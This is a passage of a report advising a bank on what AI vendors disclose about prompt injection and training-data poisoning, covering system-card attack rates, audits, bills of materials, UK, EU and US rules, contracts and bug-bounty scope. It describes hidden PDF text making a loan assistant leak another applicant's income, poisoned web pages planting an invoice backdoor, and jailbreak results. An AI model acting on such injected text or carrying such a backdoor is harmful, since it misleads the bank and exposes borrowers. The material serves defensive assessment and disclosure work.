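When Anthropic's cybersecurity or biology classifier flags a request, an older model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the harder coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer who reads only the model's name on the card could misjudge which model its attackers would face.

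The bank also needs to know which safeguards come with its form of access. Anthropic runs the probes across "many" of its products. A bank that connects its own software to the model through a programming interface should ask whether the probes check its traffic, because they cut the success rate in the harder coding test by more than three-quarters.

Anthropic's card includes a comparison with other vendors' models on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. Gray Swan took attacks that contestants had submitted in public competitions, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that worked well across different models. They span 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or sending money. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another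 company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

These figures come from a card that Anthropic wrote about its own product, and the test conditions differed between models. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards but with the classifiers that hand some requests to an older model. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Anthropic left out models that the contestants had attacked directly, because the attacks would suit those models too well. Gray Swan did not test one model, Qwen 3.8, on the scenarios that involve operating a computer through its screen. Still, the attacks came from one shared collection, which gives customers a common basis for comparison that they can't get by reading two vendors' cards. Anthropic warns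 that fixed collections can give false confidence, because a model may resist known attacks but fall to a new one.

OpenAI devotes about two pages of the GPT-6 Astra card to prompt injection. OpenAI's *Safety Overview*, written for general readers, describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That description indicates an improvement, but to estimate their own exposure, customers need to know how often attacks succeed and under what conditions.

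Earlier results show that attack success rates depend heavily on the test conditions, so a single rate for a model can mislead. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

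Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan found that tests it had labelled "without thinking" in previous Anthropic cards had let the model reason first. Anthropic explained the mistake and gave corrected figures in the Fable 5.1 card. A customer who read only an earlier card would have missed the correction.

### Trust centres, audit reports and penetration tests

A trust centre is a vendor's web portal for security documents. Anthropic uses its trust centre to publish its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks under Californian and European rules. The system card links to the framework. To get more sensitive documents, a customer typically fills in a request and accepts confidentiality terms. Amazon Web Services runs a similar portal called AWS Artifact.

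Customers most often request a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Suppose a vendor's rule is to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. The auditors might pick 25 people who left, check when each account closed and find that two stayed open for a week. The report would list those two as exceptions, along with the vendor's explanation. It also identifies any subcontractors whose work the auditors did not examine, and customers should read that part closely if the vendor rents its computers from another company.

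A good SOC 2 report gives the bank some assurance that an insider could not easily tamper with the training data, but no assurance that the data is free of web pages an outsider poisoned before a crawler collected them. That attack doesn't require access to the vendor's systems.

Some vendors also hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. An auditor awards it after checking that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and assesses risks. The certificate covers this management system, not whether a particular model is safe or its data is clean.

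In a penetration test, a vendor hires specialists to attack its systems. Customers usually get a summary with the dates, the systems tested, the number of problems at each level of severity and whether the vendor has fixed them. The vendor keeps the full report private because it may contain working instructions for an attack. The scope is the first thing to check, because even an excellent test of a vendor's login page and billing system may not show whether a borrower's PDF can hijack the model.

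### Security questionnaires

When a vendor's standard documents don't cover something a customer needs to know, the customer can send the vendor a questionnaire. Large buyers used to write their own, so vendors had to answer hundreds of slightly different versions of the same questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, offers a common questionnaire that a vendor can complete once and give to every customer. Its questions cover the security measures in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which are grouped into 18 domains. The vendor answers each question with yes, no or not applicable, usually with an explanation.

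The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is for companies that develop and train models, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations like the bank. Under the control on independent assessments, a model provider should have qualified outsiders assess it at least once a year and after significant changes. The assessors should know about AI, be independent of the team that built the system and attack the system where appropriate. The customer should get the resulting report or certificate, look for gaps that affect its own use and raise them with the provider.

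Other controls are more relevant to poisoning. The Alliance wants model providers' audit policies to cover how they select training data, and their risk assessments to focus on issues such as data quality and the model's robustness. It says providers should store evidence, including model documentation, training datasets, usage logs, security settings and output tests, so that someone can trace the links between a deployed system, its model version and the data that went into that version.

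Most of this evidence goes to auditors, and vendors are unlikely to send customers their training sets. The Alliance instead advises customers to read the audit reports and request evidence of AI-specific controls, such as safety measures and data handling. If an audit finds a critical problem that could affect a customer, the customer should track the fix and check that it addresses the risk in the customer's own system. Customers should also look at their vendor's suppliers.

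A bare "yes" is weak evidence. A vendor may tick yes when the questionnaire asks whether it has independent assessments at least annually, even if the assessors looked only at office laptops and payroll. The bank's security team could ask which model version the last assessment covered and whether it included the training data. For poisoning, it would also help to ask whether the vendor recorded the address and collection date of every web page in the training data for the version the bank uses. The vendor could support a yes with a few sample entries and an auditor's confirmation that the log covers the whole dataset. If the answer is no, the bank would at least learn that the vendor couldn't trace a poisoned page by its address.

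### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies use to find out quickly whether a newly discovered vulnerability affects them. Two widely used formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry for the bank's assistant might include the following.

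| Field | Example entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version and supplier | LoanReader 2.1, from the bank's vendor | Whether the hosted service still runs version 2.1 |
| Parent model | An open-weight model from another company | What the other company trained it on |
| Training datasets | Common Crawl, April 2026; 40,000 example conversations from a contractor | Which pages survived filtering, and who wrote the conversations |
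| Hash of the model file | A string of letters and digits | Whether the file had a backdoor when someone computed the hash |
| Software components | Names and version numbers of code libraries | Weaknesses that nobody has reported yet |
| Intended use and known limits | Summarising loan files; poor at handwriting | Limits the vendor hasn't found |

A bill of materials is most useful when something goes wrong. If a researcher reports that attackers poisoned a batch of the contractor's conversations, the bank can search its bills of materials and find out within minutes that LoanReader used that batch. Without these lists, the bank would have to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

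But listing a dataset doesn't show that it is clean. The name may not identify the contents, since two companies can download the "same" image collection and receive different pictures, as Carlini and colleagues showed with expired domains. A hash identifies the exact copy the vendor used, but that copy may already have been poisoned. In the example above, the vendor could accurately list Common Crawl and still have trained on the hacked accounting page.

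The list can also include only what its compiler knows. The vendor of LoanReader can name the parent model, but it can't list that model's training data if the developer never described it. Customers with their own copy of an open-weight model can at least compute its hash and compare it with the list, but customers of a hosted model don't have the file and must trust that the list matches what is running on the vendor's servers.

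### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) is the third edition of an annual attempt by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere to measure how much large AI developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each specific piece of information the company makes public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

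Part of that fall may reflect changes to the index. Xiong and colleagues added indicators on data acquisition, the use of models and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Harder indicators and a different set of companies can each lower the average even if no company discloses less. The rankings are still informative because all the companies face the same indicators each year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* follows the six companies that appeared in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI held the top two places among them in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic rose from fourth and fifth to first and second.

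Disclosure about training data has been much more consistently weak. Companies did poorly on data in 2023 and 2024, when the indicators covered subjects such as licences and personal information, and again in 2025, on both how they acquired their data and what it contained. Xiong and colleagues list training data, computing power and what happens after a model is released among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Stanford HAI cautions that customers can't assume a developer is forthcoming about risk assessment just because it has released its model's parameters.

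A security team can use the index to see where it will have to ask questions. The index measures public disclosure, so a vendor gets no credit for an audit report that it shows customers in confidence. A high score also does not mean that a model is hard to attack. A company could gain points by publishing a full and honest account of careless data collection.

### Vendors' reasons for withholding detail

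Anthropic has published its reasons for withholding some information. They appear in instructions staff gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, before publishing the Fable 5.1 card. Staff asked the model to compare a draft of one chapter with the company's internal discussions and judge whether the chapter was a fair summary. They listed three kinds of material the company didn't want to publish: information that would help competitors, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims it couldn't yet stand behind. Otherwise, staff wrote, they would "generally prefer to be as transparent as we can".

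In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not explaining in its GPT-4 technical report how it built the training data. This secrecy has continued with newer models. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the release of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the model's training data and methods, size and design as undisclosed.

A SOC 2 audit report is confidential because the accounting profession's rules restrict it to readers who know enough about the service to interpret it, and because it describes the company's defences in some detail.

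These reasons are stronger for some details than for others. A competitor could learn something from the exact mixture of a training set, and an attacker could use a precise description of a filter to write text that passes it. Neither seems likely to gain much from learning whether a vendor logs the address and collection date of each page, whether it scanned a particular model version for backdoors, or how many planted backdoors the scanner missed. If the vendor won't publish those facts, the bank could reasonably ask for them in confidence.

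## What must vendors disclose under laws, standards and contracts?

A vendor that declines to answer the bank's questions about poisoning usually breaks no law. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have created many disclosure duties for AI since 2024, but most of the reports go to regulators. The rules closest to the bank's questions are in a voluntary British code and the European standard based on it. A bank that wants a right to answers generally has to write that right into its contract.

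### The UK Code of Practice

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It contains 13 principles, divided into numbered provisions. A vendor that claims to meet the Code must follow every applicable provision that uses "shall", but provisions that use "should" are recommendations.

In the Code's terms, the vendor is a Developer, the bank is a System Operator and the loan officers are End-users. The bank is also a Developer if it adapts the model. The Code uses "AI vendor" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a company that sells models without developing or deploying them. Such companies are mostly outside the Code's scope.

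Provision 3.2 bears most directly on poisoning. When a vendor identifies a security threat it can't resolve, it shall tell its customers, and they shall tell their users. The message should describe the risks in detail, along with their potential impacts and what to do about them. Because no current method can rule out a backdoor, any vendor that trains on web data has an unresolved threat to report. It might write to the bank:

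"We train on public web pages, which attackers can poison. A poisoned model could give a wrong rating when a loan file contains a particular phrase. Have a loan officer check each rating before you act on it, and keep logs so that you can search for the phrase if we learn what it is."

A vendor could also meet the requirement with one line in its documentation saying that poisoning is possible, because the provision only recommends giving more detail. It sets no deadline either.

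Provisions 8.1 and 8.2 cover records. Vendors shall keep an audit trail of the system's design and their plans for maintaining it, and should make this documentation available to customers. The documentation should list the sources of training data, the system's limits and the ways the system might fail. The UK government wrote provision 8.2 to address data poisoning, reasoning that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Vendors shall therefore document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as a page's address, and the date and time of collection. Those details are enough to trace a page like the hacked accounting site, but provision 8.2 does not entitle the bank to see the record.

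Similarly, the Code requires vendors to test every model for security before release, but provision 9.3 only recommends that they share the findings with customers. A vendor can therefore meet all the Code's requirements on records and testing while showing the bank very little of either.

Some duties to communicate are firmer. Vendors must notify customers of security updates and give them the information they need to guide their own users. Under Provision 6.4, vendors and customers must each publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy, a public statement of how to report weaknesses and what will happen to the report. The bank therefore needs its own policy for the assistant.

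### Four invented organisations

The government commissioned a companion to the Code, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. The guide applies the Code's provisions to four invented organisations. The first, which builds a chatbot on another company's model, is most like the bank.

| Organisation | Unresolved threats (3.2) | Disclosure policy (6.4) | Public training data (8.2) | Test findings (9.3) |
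|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot builder using another company's model | Warn operators that document summaries are open to prompt injection, so they can check PDFs | Use the NCSC's toolkit | Log the address and time for data the chatbot looks up | Share vulnerabilities and planned mitigations |
| Software company with a fraud detector | Tell operators to watch inputs for suspicious patterns | Follow the international standard, ISO/IEC 29147 | Record origins and processing steps | Disclose that the detector catches fewer attacks involving sellers the user already deals with |
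| Large language model provider | List known risks and mitigations in public technical documentation | Follow the same standard | Record the scraping tools, collection times and any poisoning risks found | Provide detailed reports and advice on secure use |
| Small developer of a downloadable legal model | Tell users about possible misuse and suggest safeguards | Publish a contact email and promise a response within 48 hours | Require an address and time for every contribution | Publish a summary, with more detail for customers on request |

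Organisations can meet the Code in ways other than these examples, but the examples are more useful to a customer than the provisions alone. A bank that receives a vague warning about prompt injection can point to the chatbot example, which includes a specific weak point (uploaded documents) and a precaution.

Sotiropoulos suggests two levels of disclosure for the small developer. The developer would publish a summary of its security findings, including vulnerabilities such as poisoning, in community forums and invite suggestions for improvement. It would give customers who ask a fuller report with detailed risks and proposed mitigations. The summary helps those customers too, because without it they might not know what to ask for.

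The small developer also relies on outsiders to find problems. It encourages users to email when the model behaves oddly, and uses community feedback to help customers search their logs for inputs associated with toxic or biased answers, a possible sign of poisoning. This feedback is better at catching visible faults than backdoors. If someone reports poisoned data, the developer stops accepting contributions, checks its datasets and restores an earlier version of the model after testing it. It posts updates and recovery advice on a wiki.

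The guide goes further than the Code in places. Under the Code, a vendor "may" let customers see its log of changes to a model's standing instructions, while the guide recommends giving them access. The Code requires operators to tell users before updating a model but doesn't specify how long before. The guide recommends at least a month's notice and at least a month to test the new version.

### The European standard

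The UK government planned from the start to turn the Code into an international standard, and took the text to ETSI, one of three bodies the EU recognises as European standards organisations. ETSI (2025) published a technical specification in April 2025, then put it through an approval procedure involving the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. It adopted the result, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard on 8 December 2025.

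ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The provisions discussed above are nearly word for word the same as the Code's, so customers have the same entitlement to be told about unresolved threats and the same weak claim to see test results.

EN 304 223 is still voluntary. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as supporting the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act, but experts from two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are developing the standards that will underpin the Act. Meeting EN 304 223 therefore does not by itself show that a vendor complies with the law. The standard gives customers a fixed text to cite in a contract, and ETSI has a separate document on assessing whether an organisation conforms to it. The British guide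 does not cover such assessment.

### The EU AI Act

A vendor's duties to the bank under the AI Act of 2024 depend on who built the loan assistant. A *provider* develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name, and a *deployer* uses a system in its work. The Act lists assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, as a high-risk use. If the bank buys a finished product such as LoanReader to assess personal loans, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds its own assistant on a general-purpose model, the bank is likely to be the provider of the high-risk system and to have most of the duties that follow.

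The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions that cover the tested level of robustness and cybersecurity and any known circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the system must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but the Act does not require proof that the data is clean. A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must correct, withdraw or disable the system and, where applicable, inform deployers. A confirmed backdoor in LoanReader could well trigger that duty.

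Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened. They normally have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if it has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as injury, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A backdoor that nobody has triggered therefore counts as a hazard, not a serious incident.

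These high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a week before. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would include LoanReader, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, these are delays of 16 and 12 months, and the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

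The duties for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025, therefore still stand. The provider of such a model must document it for *downstream providers*, the organisations that build it into their own systems. The documents must explain what the model can and cannot do and describe the training data, including its type, its sources and how the provider selected and cleaned it. If the bank builds its own assistant, this duty is its best legal basis for asking about poisoning. But the provider can protect its trade secrets, and a broad description of sources would probably satisfy the rule without revealing whether the provider logged each page.

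In 2025, independent experts drew up a voluntary code of practice for the European Commission. Vendors that sign its transparency chapter agree to answer downstream providers' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused to. Few other commitments set a deadline for answering a customer's question, but this one covers only what the customer needs to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet its own legal duties.

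The most powerful general-purpose models carry a further duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The code of practice sets time limits for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

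Customers don't receive these reports. The five-day limit might apply if an intruder tampered with training data on the vendor's own computers, but it fits poorly if someone poisoned a web page before the vendor's crawler reached it.

### Exploited vulnerabilities and leaked personal data

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers products with digital elements, including software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send a national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, they must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

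Unlike the incident rules in the AI Act, this law also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. The reporting duty does not apply to a weakness that a researcher has demonstrated but no attacker has used. The law covers remote services mainly when they form part of a product, such as the servers behind a phone app, so it may not cover a hosted model that the bank reaches only through a programming interface.

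The Act's remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027. The draft European standard in iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* includes the rules on publishing fixed vulnerabilities. Once an update is available, the manufacturer must identify the affected product, describe the vulnerability and its severity and impact, and help users fix it. If the manufacturer can justify a delay on security grounds, it may withhold the details until users have had a chance to install the patch. Manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure. These rules suit software flaws that a patch can fix better than they suit prompt injection.

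Data protection law gives the bank a clearer right to be told about some incidents. The EU and UK GDPR require a vendor that processes personal data on the bank's behalf to tell the bank about a breach of that data without undue delay. This duty could apply if hidden text in one borrower's PDF makes the assistant reveal another borrower's payslips, even if prompt injection isn't considered a vulnerability. The bank then normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A poisoned model that gives bad ratings but leaks nothing would not usually count as a breach.

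### US state laws and federal guidance

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

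The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include cases where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A report gives the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so the bank can't get one through a records request. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers.

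New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours. New York is setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Both states also require developers to publish how they manage severe risks. That material can help the bank judge a vendor in general, but it is unlikely to cover a weakness that affects only loan files.

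Federal agencies have mostly issued guidance that does not bind private vendors, such as the NSA's 2025 recommendation that developers certify their data free of known compromises and NIST's cybersecurity guidelines for AI. The federal government has more leverage as a buyer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies that buy language models to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users and a way to send the vendor feedback. These instructions mainly concerned political neutrality and factual accuracy, but a customer concerned about security could ask for documents in the same way.

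### Who receives each report

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Required detail | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code and EN 304 223 (voluntary) | A threat the vendor can't resolve | Customers, who tell users | The threat; risks, impacts and actions are recommended | None |
| AI Act, high-risk instructions | Supply of a high-risk system | Deployers | Tested robustness and security, known limits | With the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
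| AI Act, general-purpose model documents | Supply of a model | Downstream providers | Capabilities, limits, type and origin of data | Now in force; 14 days for further questions under the code of practice |
| AI Act, high-risk incidents | Serious harm | National authority | The incident and its link to the system | 2 to 15 days, once the high-risk rules apply |
| AI Act, most powerful models | Serious incident | AI Office | The incident and possible corrective measures | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
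| Cyber Resilience Act | Active exploitation or severe incident | Cyber response team and ENISA; affected users | The vulnerability or incident, and remedies | 24 and 72 hours, then a final report; no fixed time for users |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data the vendor handles for a customer | The customer | Nature of the breach, likely effects, response | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reason it qualifies, short description | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
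| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | State oversight office | Description of the incident | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Suppose the vendor's log shows that it trained the model on the hacked accounting page, and a test confirms that the model recommends payment whenever the odd invoice code appears. No customer is known to have received an invoice with that code.

The vendor would probably not have to tell any of the regulators in the table. Nobody has suffered harm, no personal data has leaked, and there is no evidence that anyone has used the planted backdoor. A vendor that follows the UK Code would have to notify the bank of a security update that removes the backdoor, or warn the bank if the backdoor can't be removed. Any other vendor could retrain the model without telling the bank, which might never learn that for several months its assistant would have recommended paying a fraudulent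 invoice.

### What a contract can add

A contract can require notice before anyone is harmed, but standard wording often doesn't. Vendors' terms usually promise to report a "security incident", which they tend to define as unauthorised access to the customer's data. The hacked accounting page involves no such access. The bank needs a separate trigger, for example:

"The vendor will notify the bank within 72 hours of confirming that a model version the bank uses, or has used in the past 12 months, was trained on data that someone altered to change the model's behaviour."

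The word "confirming" means the vendor doesn't have to pass on every rumour, but a slow investigation could delay the notice for months. The bank could ask for an earlier, confidential warning once the vendor has found a reported page in its training data and begun testing. The bank should also require each notice to include the model versions affected, the trigger if known, what the vendor has tested, and what the bank should do in the meantime.

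The right deadline for a vendor to report an incident to a bank depends partly on the bank's own reporting obligations. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires a bank to send its regulator a first report of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A vendor that takes 72 hours to explain what went wrong may leave the bank with little to report.

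Model changes need a different notice period, because the bank has to test the new version before it goes live. Sotiropoulos recommends a month, which is a reasonable starting point for routine updates. Urgent security fixes should be exempt, because waiting a month would leave the bank exposed to a weakness the vendor already knows how to fix.

The contract can also require the vendor to answer security questions. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" could let the vendor reply without giving any useful information, so the bank might attach its questions about page logs, backdoor scans and independent tests as a schedule. The vendor would answer them before signing, update the answers with each major model version, and reply to new questions within 14 days. The bank should make clear that it is relying on these answers, so that it has some remedy if any are false.

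Audit rights let the bank check the vendor's answers. The GDPR already entitles the bank to audit how a vendor handles personal data on its behalf, but that right may not cover a training set the vendor assembled for itself. A vendor with thousands of customers will resist letting each of them inspect its systems and usually offer a SOC 2 report instead. The bank could accept that report for office and network security but ask for an independent auditor to sample the training-data log. For a page the vendor says it collected on 2 April, the auditor would check that the log entry exists, the stored text matches its hash, and the vendor can name the models trained on it.

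Banks in the EU have more bargaining power than most customers because the Digital Operational Resilience Act prescribes some of their contract terms. If a technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must cover notice periods, reporting by the supplier, and rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect the supplier's other clients, the two sides can agree on other forms of assurance. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will also need written agreements with most suppliers of its components. These agreements must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.

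Other customers may have to accept a vendor's standard terms or choose another vendor. In one of the guide's examples, the chatbot's developers ask their model supplier for contract terms that cover encryption and data retention and ban training on customer data. The supplier refuses, and they switch to one that agrees. Switching is harder when a product depends on one model's particular abilities, or when every suitable vendor refuses the same clause.

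A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon's promise to report poisoned training data helps little unless Anthropic has promised to tell Amazon. The bank should ask its direct supplier to obtain matching commitments from the model's developer, with a shorter deadline at each step up the supply chain. For a free open-weight model, the only contract may be a licence that disclaims all warranties, in which case the bank has to monitor the developer's public notices itself.

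## What happens when an outsider reports a weakness to an AI vendor?

A contract can require a vendor to warn the bank only about weaknesses the vendor knows of, and outsiders often find them first. Suppose a researcher tests LoanReader, the loan assistant in the earlier examples, on a trial account with invented applications. The researcher hides white text in a PDF, and in 3 of 20 attempts the assistant's summary includes income figures that seem to come from another applicant's file. After the researcher reports this, someone at the vendor has to read the report, accept that the vendor is responsible for fixing the problem, reproduce it, judge how serious it is and reply.

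### Finding someone to tell

The researcher will probably look first for security.txt, a short file that many companies put on their websites to say where to send reports. Some vendors use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the vendor's rules and gives researchers a reporting form. Piao and colleagues searched both platforms, a third platform, search engines and company websites for the policies of their 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from products that Gartner, a market research firm, places in nine AI categories.

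Of the 264 vendors, about 40% ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports under a published policy without paying. Another 21 gave only an email address or similar contact. The remaining 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, though a quarter of these had a security statement or a trust centre. Companies that develop models were the least likely to lack a channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

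A researcher who can't find a contact at a company for reporting a flaw may go to a journalist instead. *Policy Pulse* summarises an article by the security reporter Zack Whittaker about several such cases, including one at Home Depot, in which the news story did more damage than the flaw. A monitored email address and a security.txt file would have been an inexpensive way to avoid this.

### Is the report in scope?

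A programme's scope is the set of products and weaknesses it accepts reports about. Piao and colleagues found that only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. They divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. To check consistency, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages. They agreed closely, scoring 0.816 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them then labelled the rest.

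The table gives the number of times that policies placed a weakness in or out of scope.

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user isn't authorised to take | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

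What happens to the LoanReader report could therefore depend on how the researcher words it. The researcher could accurately describe the weakness as "prompt injection in a PDF", which some vendors exclude, or as "one applicant's file exposes another's income", which no policy in the study excluded. A sensible researcher would lead with the second description.

Data poisoning came up only seven times. Even a vendor that accepts reports of it might reject one about a poisoned web page. Someone who discovers the hacked accounting-template site can show that the page contained hidden instructions, but not that the vendor trained on it or that any model changed. Eight vendors gave lack of demonstrable impact as a reason for excluding AI reports. To demonstrate the impact of poisoning, the researcher would have to poison the vendor's model, and some programmes forbid any test that could harm their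 models. A vendor that wants to hear about poisoned pages could accept the address, the dates and the hidden text as sufficient evidence, since only the vendor can check its training logs.

Vendors gave other reasons for exclusions. Seven said the supposed attack was expected behaviour, five said researchers couldn't reproduce such problems reliably, four said the risk was low and two said no patch was possible. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and because preventing all of them may be infeasible. The first reason is convincing when someone coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but much weaker when the chatbot helps with a cyberattack, because the victims are outside the session.

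*Policy Pulse* reports that in April 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that drew harmful answers to every malicious cyber query they tried. Finding it took six hours of expert work. The newsletter urges programmes to decide in advance whether they accept such findings and who will assess them.

### Three approaches, and what the study could miss

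Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles and called 46 of them *proactive* because they said how to report at least some AI problems. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encouraged such reports and explained what they wanted. Another 29 of the 46, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly added AI products or attacks to their existing lists. The remaining eight sent AI problems to a separate contact that paid nothing.

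The largest group, 115 vendors, was *silent* on AI. A silent vendor may still fix AI weaknesses. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run code. For 49 of the silent vendors, the hosting platform's form offered AI categories, so a researcher could file an AI report without knowing whether the vendor would accept it.

The remaining 103 were *restrictive*. They comprised the 96 vendors with no channel and seven whose policies explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven was the travel site Tripadvisor, whose exclusion, from December 2018, is the earliest mention of AI that the researchers found in any policy.

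Piao and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security in 2026, but the policies they examined date from August 2025 or earlier. More than fifteen vendors had changed their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025, so some of these exclusions have probably changed since. The sample favours companies prominent enough for Gartner to list, and the researchers couldn't see the rules of private programmes or what vendors did with the reports they received. Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the acceptance rate for hallucinations as 17% in one place and 14% in another. It also says 48 vendors mentioned AI, but the 46 it classes as proactive and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53. These differences are too small to affect the main findings.

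A larger concern is that vendors' policies often don't cover the harm that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents that the researchers linked to vendors in a public database, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the 41%. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors should have somewhere to receive and track these reports, though they don't conclude that bounties should cover them.

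### Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic

The four vendors had taken different approaches by August 2025. Google handled abuse risks separately from ordinary bugs, through its Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program, on the grounds that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features." It accepted reports of model extraction because a model's architecture and parameters are valuable intellectual property.

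Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to adjust how it evaluated reports and how much it paid for them. It also published a separate severity table for common types of weakness in AI systems, so that its staff and researchers did not have to use categories designed for other software. Its definitions could be demanding. For example, it described an adversarial perturbation, an altered input that fools a model, as one that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". An altered photograph that a model misclassifies every time clearly meets this definition, but it is less clear that an attack that works on 3 attempts in 20 does. The LoanReader researcher could still report the leak of data.

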